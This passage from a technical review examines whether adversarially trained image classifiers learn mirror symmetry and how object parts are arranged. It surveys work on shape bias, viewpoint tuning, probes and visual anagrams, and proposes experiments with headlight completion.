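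A network trained with random flips sees both versions of every picture, while one trained with random shifts and rotations sees only a sample of the possible shifts and rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations to training on ImageNet, their network's accuracy on the full grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random versions raised it to 52.8%.

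The conflict seems milder in real networks than in the proof, even for shifts and rotations. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) alternated between pixel attacks, spatial attacks and combinations of the two during training. Their best CIFAR-10 network resisted spatial attacks on 76.0% of images and PGD, a pixel attack, on 54.0%. Training against only one attack raised these figures to 82.0% for spatial attacks and 56.6% for PGD. When the attacker combined a spatial attack with a stronger pixel attack, accuracy fell to 35.3%.

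Building invariance into a network can also affect its robustness to pixel changes, but results differ between transformations. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust on two simple datasets. In experiments with synthetic data, invariance did harm only when it effectively increased the number of dimensions that the training data occupied. This suggests that reflection invariance should do less harm, since a 28-by-28 image has 784 circular shifts but only one left-right mirror image. By contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) found that networks with built-in rotation and scale equivariance resisted attacks better than ordinary convolutional networks, without adversarial training. Neither result shows whether adversarial training makes a network more or less consistent under reflection.

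### Features that treat left and right views alike

Neuroscientists have a more specific measure. Some neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in artificial networks.

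They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For each layer, they calculated the dissimilarity $D_{j,k}$ between its responses to views $j$ and $k$, defined as one minus their correlation. Numbering the $n$ views from left to right makes view $n+1-k$ the mirror view of $k$. The index is the correlation between the table of dissimilarities and a copy with its columns in reverse order:

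$$\text{index}=\mathrm{corr}\big(D_{j,k},\,D_{j,\,n+1-k}\big)$$

The team left out the frontal view, which reversing the columns doesn't move.

Suppose there are only three views, and the frontal view has a dissimilarity of 1 to each profile. If the layer responds identically to both profiles, their dissimilarity is 0 and the index is $+1$. If their dissimilarity is 2, as it might be when responses change steadily with angle, the index is $-1$. A layer that responds the same way to every view has an index near zero, because the remaining differences are noise. The index is therefore high for layers that distinguish between views but not between mirrored ones.

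In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the index for faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers. It rose above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole image. Cars and boats had high values from the first layer, probably because their front and back halves are also roughly symmetric. Fruits and flowers had low values throughout, since they look much the same from every side.

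**How pooling produces invariance.** Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training first makes the convolutional features more reflection-equivariant, so that mirroring the picture mirrors the feature maps. Later units then pool these maps over positions, which removes the difference between left and right. If $f$ gives the feature maps and $h$ is an average over all positions,

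$$h(f(\tau x))=h(\tau f(x))=h(f(x))$$

For example, a map with the values (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1) in the mirrored picture, and both average 1/3. Replacing the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions gave a very similar index, so AlexNet doesn't need specially learned connections at this step.

In an untrained AlexNet, the index stayed roughly constant across layers, so the jump depends on training. But the untrained network's first layer was more equivariant than the trained network's, because random filters have no strong orientation. Several other convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, also had their highest index at a fully connected or pooling layer.

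The vision transformer they tested did not show this pattern. A transformer splits the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It doesn't have to average evenly over positions, which may explain the exception. So a result for a robust ResNet may not hold for a robust transformer.

To see how labels affect this symmetry, the team also trained four networks with the same architecture on different tasks. The first was trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and still treated left and right views of faces alike, although CIFAR-10 has no face category. The second was trained to read house numbers and showed very little of this effect. For the third, the team mirrored half of the house numbers but kept their labels, so that a mirrored 7 still counted as a 7, and the effect returned. The fourth was trained on the same images, but with the mirrored digits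 labeled as ten separate classes, and the effect disappeared again.

The last two networks differed only in their labels. The individual digits were no more symmetric than before, so the result depended on whether a picture and its mirror image belonged to the same class. Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the effect to learning to discriminate between symmetric categories, but the house-number experiment supports a weaker condition, that mirroring leaves the category unchanged. Most robust models are trained on randomly flipped images with unchanged labels, so they should meet that condition without learning that a car's two headlights match.

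Another experiment shows more clearly how the index differs from a measure of object structure. The team kept only the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to the responses of selected units, then shuffled patches of these pixels around the picture. The index kept most of its value, so similar local features were enough to produce most of the effect, however they were arranged. A network could therefore score highly on the index and still produce a class template.

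Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (*Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, 2025) argue that part of the result could be explained by simple image properties, which change in similar ways whether a head turns left or right. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised brightness and contrast, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that pretrained networks give more weight to the centre of the picture, which can make such corrections ineffective. The untrained control doesn't fully answer this, because an untrained network hasn't learned to favour the centre. The house-number experiment is harder to explain this way, since both networks saw the same pictures in training and testing.

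**Measuring equivariance directly.** The team measured equivariance by correlating the feature maps of a mirrored picture with the mirrored feature maps of the original. This misses some forms of equivariance. For example, a filter that subtracts the brightness on the left from that on the right gives exactly the opposite response in a mirrored picture, so the correlation is $-1$ even though the response changes predictably. The measure also misses pairs of channels that swap roles when the picture is mirrored.

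Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid having to specify how the features should change. They compare the pattern of similarities between pictures before and after the transformation. Put the features of many photographs into the rows of a matrix $X$, put those of the transformed copies into $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. A simple version of their measure, called linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

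$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the transformation only permutes the features, changes their signs or rotates them in feature space, CKA is exactly 1. Shuffling the pairs, so that each photograph goes with a transformed copy of another, gives the chance level. The team concentrated on 90-degree rotations and found that augmentation usually increased consistency. The same calculation works for reflection.

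A high CKA doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Mirroring only rearranges the pixels, so the raw pixels also score exactly 1. CKA can also be low for features that are equivariant but change in a more complicated way. In one test, the team relabelled the outputs of an equivariant filter without losing any information, and CKA fell to 0.04. Comparisons of robust and standard models should therefore include the same architecture before training, and look at which layers change.

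Where invariance seems to arise also depends on the measure. Lenc and Vedaldi found that AlexNet became largely invariant to horizontal flips by its third or fourth convolutional layer, well before the jump in the viewpoint index. They learned maps from an image's features to those of its mirror image and checked which features needed no correction, rather than correlating entire feature maps.

Measured equivariance also depends on which images are used. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) tested 410 classifiers on shifts, rotations and shears, and reported that models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less on unusual images. A car with a grey square over one headlight is unusual, so the measurement should include masked images as well as ordinary photographs.

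### Probes and the comparison between two sides

When a probe succeeds in reading some information from a frozen network's features, the probe itself may have done the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for language models. They trained the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary labels, which it could solve only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

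$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 88% on arbitrary labels therefore says little about the network.

A good control for symmetry detection would use patterns whose right half is a copy of the left half, scrambled the same way in every pattern. If a probe learns to detect this arbitrary arrangement as easily as mirror symmetry, it is probably comparing the two halves itself rather than reading out a comparison the network has made.

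Before retraining whole networks on their noise patterns, Sundaram and colleagues trained probes with two fully connected layers on the frozen features. The probes did poorly on every set of test patterns, although their training had converged. Without a control task, a probe's failure is easier to interpret than its success, but this result applies only to probes of that size and kind. Retraining all the layers helped a great deal, but the networks still had trouble with patterns whose two halves were far apart.

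The retrained networks' mistakes suggest that they had not learned to compare the two halves of a pattern. If they had, they should have had more trouble with asymmetric patterns that were nearly symmetric. But the left and right halves were about as similar in the patterns the networks got wrong as in those they got right. The last features before the output mostly reflected whether a central band was present, or reflected symmetry only when the band was narrow.

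*The canonical deep neural network as a model for human symmetry processing* (Bonneh and Tyler, 2025) found a weak symmetry signal with a different method. Bonneh and Tyler gave random-dot patterns to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and compared its responses to symmetric and scrambled versions. The difference was negligible in the earliest layers and peaked at the first fully connected layer, the same stage at which the viewpoint index jumps in AlexNet. Even there, the difference would allow only about 75% correct decisions, whereas people distinguish such patterns almost perfectly after a tenth of a second. The dots ran up to the axis, so small symmetric shapes beside it may have contributed to the signal. Sundaram and colleagues removed that cue by using wide gaps.

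Training makes AlexNet treat mirrored views alike, yet frozen features from similar networks are poor at detecting symmetry. Both can be true because the two tasks need different information. An invariant network gives $x$ and $\tau x$ the same features whether or not $x$ is symmetric. Detecting symmetry requires comparing the two sides of a single picture, and averaging over positions tends to discard the information about which side a feature came from.

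A two-pixel picture shows the difference between a reflection-invariant feature and one that detects symmetry. Let the pixels $v$ and $h$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. The sum $v+h$ is reflection-invariant because swapping the pixels doesn't change it. The picture is symmetric when $v=h$, or equivalently when the product $vh$ is $+1$. No weighted sum of the two pixels with a single threshold can separate the two symmetric pictures from the two asymmetric ones. In the earlier two-pixel classifier, the same product made the fill depend on the visible pixel, so a symmetry probe and a completion test both test for an interaction between the two sides.

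A network might be able to compare headlights but not arbitrary patterns such as random dots, so a more relevant probe would use cars. The experimenter would take two headlight designs, $P$ and $Q$, and make four versions of each car, two with matching headlights ($PP$ and $QQ$) and two with mismatched headlights ($PQ$ and $QP$). Each design appears equally often on each side, so neither headlight on its own shows whether the pair matches.

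Suppose that a probe's score $s$ is the sum of one number for the left headlight and another for the right. Then

$$s(P,P)+s(Q,Q)=s(P,Q)+s(Q,P)$$

A probe that only adds up evidence from the two sides can't score both matching pairs above a threshold and both mismatched pairs below it. It can get at most three of the four right, so an accuracy above 75% requires something more. Even an untrained network might provide this, because its layers mix inputs nonlinearly. The control task should therefore give every design an arbitrary partner and train the probe to recognise those pairs. If real matches are no easier to learn than arbitrary ones, the features don't favour matching.

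The same four pictures also allow a test without a probe. Let $s$ now be the network's raw score for "car" and calculate

$$I=s(P,P)+s(Q,Q)-s(P,Q)-s(Q,P)$$

In the two-pixel example, $I$ is 0 for the linear score and 8 for the score with the interaction $2vh$. A positive average over many cars and designs would suggest that the network has learned to treat matching headlights as stronger evidence of a car than mismatched ones. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a network that adds up the evidence and then applies a nonlinear function to the total can also produce a nonzero value. Repeating the test with arbitrary partners provides a control here too. The test needs only four ordinary predictions per car, so it would be a sensible first experiment on a robust model.

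### Changing a feature and watching the fill

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that a feature influences the fill, an experimenter has to change the feature and see whether the fill changes.

Arnold and Gröbner did this for another visual preference in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026). They used BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in masked patches. BEiT represents each patch with one of a fixed set of visual codes, and its choice of code is easier to trace than individual pixel values.

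The team drew 10,000 black darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch, and masked the notch. BEiT could restore the notch with white patches or fill it with black ones to make a triangle. It reliably predicted the triangle, which is convex (it has no notches).

To find the source of this preference, the team looked at BEiT's attention heads, the components that move information between patches. Each head adds a vector $o$ to a running total, from which the model chooses its codes. Its direct contribution to the choice is

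$$\text{attribution}=(o^\top W)_{\text{black}}-(o^\top W)_{\text{white}}$$

where $W$ converts the vector into scores for the visual codes. A positive value favours the triangle. The running total stayed close to neutral until the last layer, but one head in the first layer consistently pushed slightly towards black. A head in a later layer pushed the other way.

Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of the first-layer head by a constant. When they used 0.3, BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle towards the notched shape. This is much stronger evidence than the attribution alone, because they changed only one head. But they tried multiple heads, with factors between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1, so testing the chosen head and factor on new shapes would help to confirm the result. It would also help to mask a patch inside a solid triangle. If weakening the head turned that patch white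 as well, the head would push predictions towards black in general rather than towards convex shapes.

The experiment doesn't test symmetry, because when the two long sides of a dart are equal, the dart and the completed triangle are symmetric about the same axis. BEiT was also trained to fill in masked patches, unlike a robust classifier. The method needs several changes before it can show how a robust classifier matches headlights.

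1. Run the counterpart swap and confirm that the fill follows the visible headlight. Without a positive average $D$, there is no effect to trace.
2. Look for candidate features. Keep headlight $P$ in the picture, but replace the activity of one channel with its activity when $Q$ was there. A channel is a candidate if this moves the gradient in the masked patch towards the gradient that $Q$ produces.
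3. Using different cars, weaken the candidate at every step of the search and measure $D$ again.
4. Weaken other, equally active channels in the same way. The candidate should reduce $D$ more than they do.

A ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over positions and calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. These final steps only add up evidence from different places. Any interaction between the headlights in the raw class score must therefore arise earlier, in units whose input area includes both, so those are the natural units to examine. In an adversarially trained transformer, a single attention head could connect the headlights directly, which would make the experiment closer to Arnold and Gröbner's. It would still need $D$ as its outcome, because a classifier has no visual codes to choose from.

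Weakening a channel could also reduce $D$ simply by making every headlight fainter, so the experimenter should check that the fills still look like headlights and that the network's accuracy hasn't fallen. The result would be clearest if the network still produced a convincing headlight but no longer adapted it to the visible one.

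## Whether robust training teaches the arrangement of parts

Matching headlights are a small part of a car's structure, and a network could learn where the other parts belong without comparing the two headlights. The main evidence that robust training teaches anything about where parts belong comes from tests on images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. On these tests, robust models answer more like people than standard models do.

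### Shape bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the usual measure. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, whose shape and texture point to different classes. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

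$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50. It rose to 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue.

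Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training pushes networks in the same direction. They tested ResNet-18s on altered pictures from Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Stylising a picture, or saturating it until nearly every pixel value is close to 0 or 1, removes much of its texture but keeps its outlines. Cutting it into a grid of squares and shuffling them keeps the texture but removes the overall shape. The table shows accuracy on pictures that the network had classified correctly before they were altered.

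| Test pictures | Standard (%) | Underfitted standard (%) | Robust, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Heavily saturated | 20.0 | 23.1 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled, 4 squares | 84.8 | 75.6 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 16 squares | 51.5 | 33.4 | 20.1 |

The underfitted network is a standard network whose ordinary accuracy (69.0%) is close to the robust network's (66.4%). Zhang and Zhu included it to check whether weaker networks generally behave this way. They concluded that robust networks are better at capturing long-range correlations such as shapes.

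The saturated pictures suggest that robust networks rely more on outlines, but the shuffled ones are weaker evidence. With 16 squares, the robust network scored 31 points below the standard network, and the underfitted network, which had no adversarial training, scored 18 points below the standard network. On the other shuffled dataset, Tiny ImageNet, underfitting explained only about 1 point of the 9-point gap.

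A large drop in accuracy on shuffled pictures is weak evidence that a network knows how parts fit together, because shuffling also breaks outlines and adds a false edge at every seam. A network that used long contours would suffer from this even if it had learned nothing about where a car's wheels belong. People do know where the wheels belong, yet their accuracy falls less. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that people kept 76% of their usual accuracy on photographs cut into 36 squares and shuffled, while a standard ResNet-50 kept 28%.

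The same ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with nine larger squares and 80% when a filter smoothed away texture. It seems to have depended mostly on small local shapes and little on texture or overall layout.

### Simple features in shape-biased networks

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the cue-conflict test on standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with an $L_2$ budget of 3 for the adversarial training. The average shape bias was 24.6% for the standard networks and 67.1% for the robust ones. The robust ResNet-50 also recognised 22.3% of silhouettes, compared with 4.0% for the standard ResNet-50.

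They then looked at the hidden units with Network Dissection, which compares where a unit is active in a picture with where people have marked about 1,400 concepts, and labels the unit with the concept that fits best. The robust GoogLeNet had 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors than the standard one, but 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors. If robust networks recognised objects from their parts and layout, one might expect them to have more object and part detectors than standard networks.

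A unit labelled "texture" can also help a network recognise a shape. Chen and colleagues switched units off one at a time and counted how many decisions changed. One texture unit in the standard AlexNet responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clock faces, and switching it off changed some decisions that had matched the shape of a car or a clock. A network can apparently classify a car "by shape" partly because the picture contains circles, wherever they are.

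In the robust AlexNet, texture units mattered about equally for decisions based on shape and on texture. Chen and colleagues describe the robust units as generalists that detect low-level features. This is more consistent with a class template than with a learned layout.

### How shape bias rises when texture fades

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of one model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and another that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

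Counting correct shape answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because both cues affect the same answer. Suppose a cat's outline adds 2 to the score for "cat" and the elephant skin adds 3 to the score for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant". If training cuts the skin's contribution to 1, the answer changes to "cat", even though the outline still contributes 2.

Pictures with little or no texture are a better test of whether shape recognition itself has improved. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested robust networks, including the XCiT family of transformers, on several kinds of these pictures. The robust models in the table were trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The first row shows the share of all cue-conflict images classified by shape, which is why people score lower than 95.9%.

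| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (%) | Robust ResNet-50 (%) | XCiT-S12 (%) | Robust XCiT-S12 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.4 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Edge drawings | 23.8 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 87.1 |
| Sketches | 61.3 | 60.5 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 91.6 |

Adversarial training raised the transformer's cue-conflict score by 21 points but its silhouette score by only 2, and it lowered the score on edge drawings by 6. The ResNet-50 gained 26 points on cue conflict and 11 on silhouettes, while its scores on edge drawings and sketches barely changed. Some of the ResNet's improvement therefore seems to go beyond ignoring texture, but most of the gain in both networks appeared only on images that had a texture to ignore.

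Robust networks probably ignore it because they respond mainly to coarse patterns. When Zhang and Zhu blurred away the fine detail in Caltech-256 pictures, a robust network classified 71.1% correctly and a standard one 15.8%. When they kept only the fine detail, the robust network's accuracy was 3.6% and the standard one's was 16.5%. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training pictures also reduces texture bias substantially, without any attacks, while random cropping increases it.

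The cue-conflict images contribute to the problem. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became less salient, even though the networks were unchanged.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that presents shape and texture in separate pictures. For each cue, they average $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of classes. On the old cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a clearly higher shape bias than the baseline. On the new pictures, their preference between shape and texture did not change significantly ($p = 0.489$), and they did not make more use of either cue. Kim and colleagues had expected adversarial training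 to have no effect and counted this result in favour of their benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful. A sample of 12 networks could also be too small to detect a small change.

### The same sixteen patches as two animals

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Fenil Doshi and colleagues directly tested whether models are sensitive to the arrangement of parts. They used pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches are arranged to form two different animals.

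The pictures come from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The model estimated the noise twice per step, first for the picture as it stood, with a prompt for a wolf, say, and then for the same picture with its patches rearranged, with a prompt for an elephant. The team put the patches of the second estimate back in their original order and added it to the first, so each step made the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other.

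There are nine animals and 72 pairs. For a network $f$, the Configural Shape Score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[f\big(x_i^{(1)}\big)=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f\big(x_i^{(2)}\big)=y_i^{(2)}\Big]$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct animals. The bracket counts as 1 if the network names both correctly and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets both right one time in 81, or about 1.2%. Ignoring texture can't raise the score by itself, because the texture is the same in both pictures.

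A network might still succeed by using only the seams, since different patches touch in the two arrangements. The team checked this with BagNets, networks whose units each cover a window of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The patches are 64 pixels wide, so these windows can straddle a seam but can't fit a whole patch. BagNets classify 41% to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, yet the three networks recognised only two, one and four of the 72 pairs. This rules out very small clues at the seams, but not clues of intermediate size, such as a curve that runs 80 pixels across two patches.

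| Model | Training | Pairs recognised | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.61 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Matching views of the same picture, without labels | 44 | 61.11 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with captions | 56 | 77.78 |

The last three are vision transformers of similar size. General accuracy doesn't explain the differences between them, because the ViT-B/16 trained on labels and the SigLIP model have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%). The team credits training that makes a network reconcile local views with global ones. DINOv2, for example, learns to give a small crop the same output as a larger view. But the DINOv2 and SigLIP models also learned from far more pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

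### What happened to the score under adversarial training

The team also tested ten ResNet-50s trained with $L_2$ budgets from 0 to 5. Shape bias rose with the training budget, but the Configural Shape Score did not. Training on stylised pictures also raised shape bias a lot, with little or no change in the score. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that robust training doesn't teach the arrangement of parts, at least in this architecture.

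With 72 pairs, the standard error of a score near 17% is about 4 percentage points, so a small improvement would be hard to see. The team later made 1,440 pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point, and retested all 86 models in the study. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so the team is unlikely to have missed a large effect of robust training.

The score also depends on how well a network recognises single pictures, which is a subtler difficulty. Suppose two networks each name half of the pictures correctly. One responds only to the patches, so it gets only one picture right in every pair and scores 0. The other gets pictures right independently of one another, so it recognises both in a quarter of the pairs and rightly scores higher, at 25%.

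The score also falls when a network becomes worse at recognising animals. Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones, so an unchanged score could hide a slight improvement in how they use the arrangement of parts. Comparing the score with accuracy on single pictures would help settle whether it does.

An earlier measure by some of the same researchers does show a small gain. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, used 3,925 ordinary photographs instead of generated paintings. Their index compares a network's features for a photograph with its features for altered copies:

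$$\text{index}=\text{tolerance of shifts, rotations and scaling}-\text{tolerance of scrambling}$$

A network that represented shape ideally would score 1 on the index, because its features would stay the same when an object moved and change completely when the object's parts were rearranged. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias by 0.511 and its index by 0.08. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias by 0.600 but raised the index only from 0.242 to 0.250.

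Adversarial training raised the index more than stylised training did, though the index remained far from 1. The gain may come from a reliance on contours rather than from learning how parts are arranged. Scrambling breaks long contours, so the features of a network that relies on them change more, which raises the index.

### Long-range interactions

To recognise both animals in a pair, a network has to combine information from different patches. The anagram team tested how far that information has to travel in DINOv2-B/14, which divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of cells. The cells exchange information through attention, and the team blocked part of this exchange in one layer at a time:

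1. In the first condition, each cell could receive information only from cells at most one or two steps away.
2. In the second, it could receive information only from cells farther away than that.

The class token, a summary that the network uses for its final answer, could always draw on every cell. The score fell steeply when cells could use only their neighbours, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they could use only distant cells. The lower-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant cells.

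The two conditions remove very different numbers of connections, however. A cell near the middle of the grid has 13 cells within two steps, counting itself, and 243 beyond, so the first condition removes about 95% of its connections and the second only about 5%. Leaving each cell with 13 randomly chosen distant connections would be a fairer comparison. Two steps is also just 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram patch, so some of the "long-range" connections lie within a single patch. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs connections beyond each cell's nearest neighbours, but it doesn't show that those connections must reach distant parts of the animal.

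In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain what the middle layers do by separating information about position from information about content. In high-scoring models, positions stayed well ordered into the deeper layers, while each cell's content picked up context from distant cells. When the researchers removed this context in the middle layers, the score fell sharply.

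Long-range connections are not sufficient, though, since ViT-B/16 has them too and still recognised only 17 pairs. How a network represents position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the grid. Variants with rotary position encoding, which makes the exchange between two cells depend on their relative position, scored 51.38%, although they also learned from labels. If the training recipes were otherwise alike, this change raised the score far more than any amount of adversarial training did for a ResNet-50.

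In the anagram study, ResNet-50's features for two pictures made of the same patches were more alike than its features for two different pictures of the same animal, even in the last layer. In EVA-CLIP G/14, a high-scoring transformer trained with captions, the pictures of the same animal were more alike by the later layers. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a robust ResNet-50, but it would show whether adversarial training changes which pair is more alike.

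### From recognising an arrangement to completing one

All the robust models in the anagram study were ResNet-50s. A robust transformer could behave differently, particularly one with rotary position encoding, but nobody seems to have published a Configural Shape Score for one. Gavrikov and colleagues found that robust training hardly helped XCiT with silhouettes and made it worse at edge drawings, which gives little reason to expect a large improvement, although neither test measures arrangement directly.

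A convolutional network can evidently learn to use a larger layout when its training favours this, so the architecture may not be the main obstacle. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50s on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved gradually, as a child's vision does. They tested the networks on scenes whose elements form a hidden shape, such as buildings and trees laid out to look like an animal. A standard ResNet-50 identified the shape 8.7% of the time, one trained on stylised pictures 14.3%, and the best of the new networks 36.2%.

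The anagrams are also painted in black on grey, which could put robust networks at a disadvantage because they learned from photographs. The anagram team notes that even low-scoring models can recognise single anagram pictures, so the style probably isn't the main reason for low scores. Adversarial training also had only a modest effect on the earlier index, which uses photographs.

A more serious limitation is that recognising an arrangement is different from completing one. A network could identify both animals from their rough outlines alone, without learning where the eyes belong, so it could score well and still paint an eye in the wrong place. A network with a low score could also still paint matching headlights. Predicting one round headlight from another requires a link between two particular parts, which a network could learn without learning how the rest of the car fits together.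 Still, a ResNet-50 that responds so strongly to which patches are present seems more likely to fill a gap with a class template than with a part chosen to suit the layout.

An experimenter could test this by combining the two methods. The experimenter would mask one headlight, leave a border of unchanged pixels around the mask, and cut the rest of the car into squares separated by thin grey lines. The completion search would then run twice with the same label and starting colour, once with the squares in their proper places and once with them shuffled. The grey lines appear in both versions, so they can't explain a difference between the fills. If the robust model produces the same headlight both times, the arrangement of the car's parts had no influence on it.
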